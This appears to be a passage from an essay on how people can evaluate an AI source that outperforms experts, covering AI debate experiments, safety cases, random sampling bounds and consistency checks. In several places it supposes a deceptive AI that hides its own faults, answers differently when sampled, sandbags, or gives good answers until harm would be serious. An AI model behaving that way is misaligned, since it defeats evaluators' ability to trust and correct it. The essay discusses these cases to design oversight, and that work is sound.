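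Scoring each idea separately can't reveal this problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. Using several AI systems may not help much if they learned from the same texts, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends independent datasets and search procedures. One system is designed to suggest "alien" hypotheses by taking into account which researchers are likely to make a connection themselves. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi describes this system but doubts that AI recommenders in general can reach radically new ideas. One difficulty is that they learn mostly from published research, which funding and publication bias have filtered.

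Science as a whole may be narrowing too. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers and found that research using AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other research (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*). Most of the period they studied came before modern language models, and AI may simply attract researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data. The effect is also small, but it is a reason to keep some searches independent of AI while still using AI for others.

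### Asking the source about its own faults

The chemists could ask the source to list the ways it might be wrong. But a complete list requires the competence and honesty that the chemists are trying to assess. A human simulator would list the faults that people expect such a system to have, and a deceptive source could list every fault except its own.

The list can still be useful even if the source is unreliable. If the source says that it ignores damp, the chemists can test it on damp samples, whatever they think of its honesty. But its failure to name a fault is only weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist.

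Dellsén's formula shows how weak the evidence from an empty list is. Suppose the source would name 90% of the faults that don't affect its candour, but none of the faults that do. If the two kinds are equally common, the search has a sensitivity of only 0.45. If there was a 20% chance beforehand that the source had no serious fault, an empty list raises it to only 31%. A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 would raise it to 71%.

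### Rewarding an opponent

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving another AI a reason to find the faults. Two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. If the source claims the compounds will form a poisonous gas, its opponent can win by pointing out something the source overlooked, such as a coating on the containers that keeps the compounds apart. The opponent can be as capable as the source, so it may think of explanations that would never occur to the judge.

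In several experiments, judges have answered questions about a text they couldn't read. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the text, and 74% of the time after talking to only one reader, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

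Results for other kinds of questions are less clear. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that debate helped AI judges more than a single adviser did. But when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately with AI debates than with a single AI adviser.

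In all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer, and in the reading tests a debater could often win by quoting the relevant passage. No such passage exists for what happens in a warehouse after forty years. Debate can still help the chemists if the opponent raises something they can check, such as the coating, but training also rewards the opponent for persuasive but false objections. Two copies of the same model are also likely to overlook many of the same things.

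Sometimes an opponent can tell that an argument is wrong but not where the mistake is. Suppose the source presents a 100-step argument with one false step, and every step looks equally convincing to both systems. If the judge has time to check only one step, and the opponent has to guess which one, the opponent has a 1% chance of exposing the mistake. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

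A 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras lets the opponent assign probabilities to the steps instead of identifying the false one. This is useful because small doubts add up. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. They proved that an honest debater can win under their rules without far more computing power than its opponent, but only if the argument isn't too sensitive to small changes in these probabilities.

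Gottweis and colleagues also use the word "debate" for part of Co-Scientist, in which AI agents argue over which hypotheses are best. These debates improved the system's rankings, but the researchers didn't test whether a human judge can use a debate to supervise an AI that knows more than the judge does.

### Conjurors in the laboratory

People with different knowledge can also suggest possibilities that specialists miss. In 1979, Washington University in St. Louis received $500,000 for a new laboratory to research psychic powers, run by the physicist Peter Phillips. The magician James Randi wrote to warn Phillips about tricks that subjects might use and offered to help, but the laboratory didn't accept at first. Meanwhile, two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, volunteered as psychics while secretly working with Randi, who called the hoax Project Alpha.

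For example, the researchers measured metal spoons and labelled each one with a paper tag on a loop of string. Shaw and Edwards swapped the tags. When the researchers measured the spoons again, each appeared to have changed shape. More accurate measurements would only have made the change look more certain. The researchers needed somebody to ask whether the tags were on the right spoons, as a conjuror naturally would.

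The laboratory tightened its methods in 1981 after criticism from Randi and other researchers, and the two then had much less success. Randi revealed the hoax in 1983. The episode shows how much an outsider can contribute, and that specialists may ignore an outsider's offer to help.

It is less clear who the outsiders should be for AI. Conjurors know how people deceive each other, but nobody has comparable experience with a system that outperforms every expert. Fraud investigators, people who write examinations and computer security researchers might each think of something that chemists wouldn't. But such expertise can fail, as when a circus manager watched Clever Hans's owner and saw no signals.

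### Objections and tests nobody has thought of

Engineers who want to use a dangerous system often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use. To find weaknesses in the argument, they can list its *defeaters*, the reasons it might fail. In a 2015 report for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish three kinds. For an argument that the compounds are safe to store together, they might be:

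- A reason to think the conclusion is false, such as an old store where the same compounds produced gas. This is a rebutting defeater.
- A reason to doubt the evidence, such as a faulty gas detector. This is an undermining defeater.
- A reason why the conclusion might be false even if the evidence is right, such as a reaction too slow to notice in a year's test. This is an undercutting defeater.

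The report describes confidence in terms of how many of the identified defeaters the engineers have eliminated, which leaves out any defeaters that nobody identified. A team that thinks of five defeaters and eliminates them all appears to have finished, but it may understand the system much less well than a team that thinks of twenty and eliminates eighteen. Writing the defeaters down still helps, because other people can see what is missing. Researchers could also plant mistakes in a safety case to see how many the reviewers find, much as they plant flaws in models in auditing games.

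In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections* (2014), Moti Mizrahi extends Stanford's reasoning from theories to arguments. Philosophers have often accepted arguments to which somebody later found a serious objection, so he concludes that the arguments they accept now probably have unconceived objections too. A well-known example is the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with cases in which someone has a justified true belief by luck and so doesn't seem to know. Readers could follow the cases immediately. A safety case may also have a serious objection that nobody has thought of, even after every reviewer has approved it.

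Mizrahi's argument has the same weakness as Stanford's, since the overturned arguments we remember are not a fair sample. It also applies to itself, because there could be an unconceived objection to it. But it shows that the chemists can't escape the problem by listing objections instead of explanations.

In *Extending the argument from unconceived alternatives*, Rowbottom (2019) extends the reasoning to experiments, instruments, methods, observations and several other things that scientists may have failed to conceive. For evaluators, an unconceived test can matter as much as an unconceived explanation. The team that looked for deliberate underperformance in AI models already had the right explanation but lacked a reliable test. Unconceived tests can also be a reason for hope, because two explanations that seem impossible to tell apart may differ in a way that nobody has thought to measure.

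Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, argues that physicists should build as many alternatives to an accepted theory as they can, even when the theory is doing well. One reason he gives is that an alternative may suggest a test of the accepted theory that would otherwise be "left unimagined". He wants people to develop these alternatives in detail, which takes far more work than listing them. For the chemists, that would mean taking an explanation such as "good only where checked" and working out which of the source's answers would be wrong if it were true.

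### Sampling the claims themselves

Random sampling can put an upper limit on the error rate without any list of explanations. Suppose a chemical company wants to rely on 10,000 claims a source has made about ordinary reactions. It tests 300 of them, chosen at random, and all are true.

Let e be the share of the claims that are false. Each claim drawn at random then has a chance of 1 − e of being true, and the chance that n of them are all true is

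(1 − e)ⁿ

The company wants to know how high e could be without making a perfect sample very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of e for which

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so

e ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 claims, the limit is about 1%. The company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in twenty. This isn't quite the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely different error rates were beforehand.

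The derivation doesn't depend on why the source was right, so the limit is the same whether the source used knowledge of chemistry, a shortcut that works for these claims, or a method nobody has imagined. The same arithmetic gives the 0.3% limit from the chemists' 1,000 perfect answers.

The rule requires the company to be able to check any claim it draws, though each check can take a lot of work because only 300 are needed. The checks must also be accurate. If they wrongly pass half of the false claims, the limit rises to about 2%. If they pass every false claim of a certain kind, the sample sets no limit on errors of that kind.

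The source must also not behave differently when the company samples it. For a fixed set of claims, the company can ensure this by making the source state all 10,000 before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't give better answers to the 300. But this doesn't cover answers the source gives next month, when the source or the questions may have changed, so the company has to keep sampling.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system, each on a new sample of 300, and releases the first that gets a perfect score. If every version has an error rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Anyone relying on the result needs to know how many versions failed.

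A low overall error rate can also hide a dangerous group of errors. If 50 of the 10,000 claims concern explosives and all 50 are false, the overall error rate is only 0.5%, and a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. The company should therefore sample claims about explosives separately, and with only 50 it could check them all.

### Claims that no sample can include

Now suppose the company can check only 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, because the other 1,000 are about what will happen in forty years. It draws 300 from the 9,000, and all are true. The error rate is then below about 1% among the 9,000, but it could be anything from 0% to 100% among the other 1,000. Up to 90 of the checkable claims and all 1,000 of the others might be false, so the upper limit on the error rate for all 10,000 is about 11%.

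A larger sample doesn't solve this. Even if the company checked all 9,000 and found no mistakes, it would have to explain why the source was right before it could extend the result to the other 1,000, and its list of explanations might again be incomplete.

Some claims can be checked by waiting. The company could record what the source predicts will happen to stored compounds after one, five and ten years, then sample each group at those times. High accuracy throughout the ten years would be encouraging, but extending the result to forty years would still require assuming that nothing important changes in the remaining thirty.

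When claims are expensive but possible to check, checking a small sample may be worth the money. If each check costs $1 million, 300 checks would cost $300 million, while 30 would cost $30 million. If all 30 claims turned out to be true, the upper limit on the share of false claims would be about 10%. That limit is too high for running a nuclear plant, but it might be low enough for deciding which medicines to study next.

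### Looking for contradictions

Evaluators can sometimes find a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose a source says there is a 70% chance that the compounds will form a poisonous gas within forty years, and in another conversation says there is a 50% chance that they won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

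In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this idea to test AI systems on questions where people couldn't reliably judge the answers. A chess program stronger than any human player sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, so at least one evaluation had to be wrong. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the experimenters added a crime to the defendant's record.

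Paleka and colleagues later tested language models that forecast events, and found that models with more consistent probabilities also tended to make more accurate forecasts. This is useful because evaluators can measure consistency without waiting for the outcomes. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically to be consistent.

The chemists could check the source's claims against the laws of chemistry without making the catalyst. A reaction gives off or absorbs the same total heat whether it happens in one step or several, so the source's figures for the separate steps should add up to its figure for the whole. A catalyst speeds up a reaction and its reverse by the same factor, so the source's claims about the two directions should agree.

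Contradictions can reveal that a source is unreliable, but a source can pass every consistency test and still be wrong. Newton's physics gives consistent but false answers about objects moving close to the speed of light. A human simulator would be consistent wherever human beliefs are consistent, and a careful liar would avoid contradictions.

### Acting without believing

The chemists can act on a claim before they decide whether it is true. Stanford's instrumentalists do this when they use a theory without believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. For the purpose of a trial, a lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it.

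If the chemists accept the claim about the gas, they might move one of the compounds to another building. If the claim is false, they waste the cost of the move. They should still use ordinary chemistry to check that the new building is suitable, because one possible explanation of the source's success is that it gives good answers until bad advice would do serious damage. If they know the move is safe, they don't have to rule out that explanation first.

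A company interested in the catalyst can limit its losses by running a small trial before building a plant. Suppose a full ammonia plant would cost $1 billion, and the company's engineers could make and test a small amount of the catalyst for $5 million. If the claim is false, the company loses $5 million instead of $1 billion. The trial also tests the claim directly, so the company no longer has to estimate how much weight to give explanations it hasn't thought of. The company can run the trial only once somebody knows how to make the catalyst.

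AI developers can use the same principle. In 2025, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for an AI system trained through debate. Their argument requires that the system be mostly honest, that it remain so in use, and that people use it only where some errors are tolerable. Suggesting experiments meets the last condition more easily than running a power grid, where a single mistake might be catastrophic.

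People also need to consider how many of their decisions depend on the same source. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions, each based on an unchecked claim, and loses $1 million for each claim that is false. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, the company should expect to lose about $10 million and will almost never lose more than $20 million. Now suppose the claims all come from one source, and there is a 1% chance that an overlooked fault in it makes all 1,000 false. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the company now has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. If it can't afford to lose more than $50 million, it should base no more than 50 such decisions on one source.
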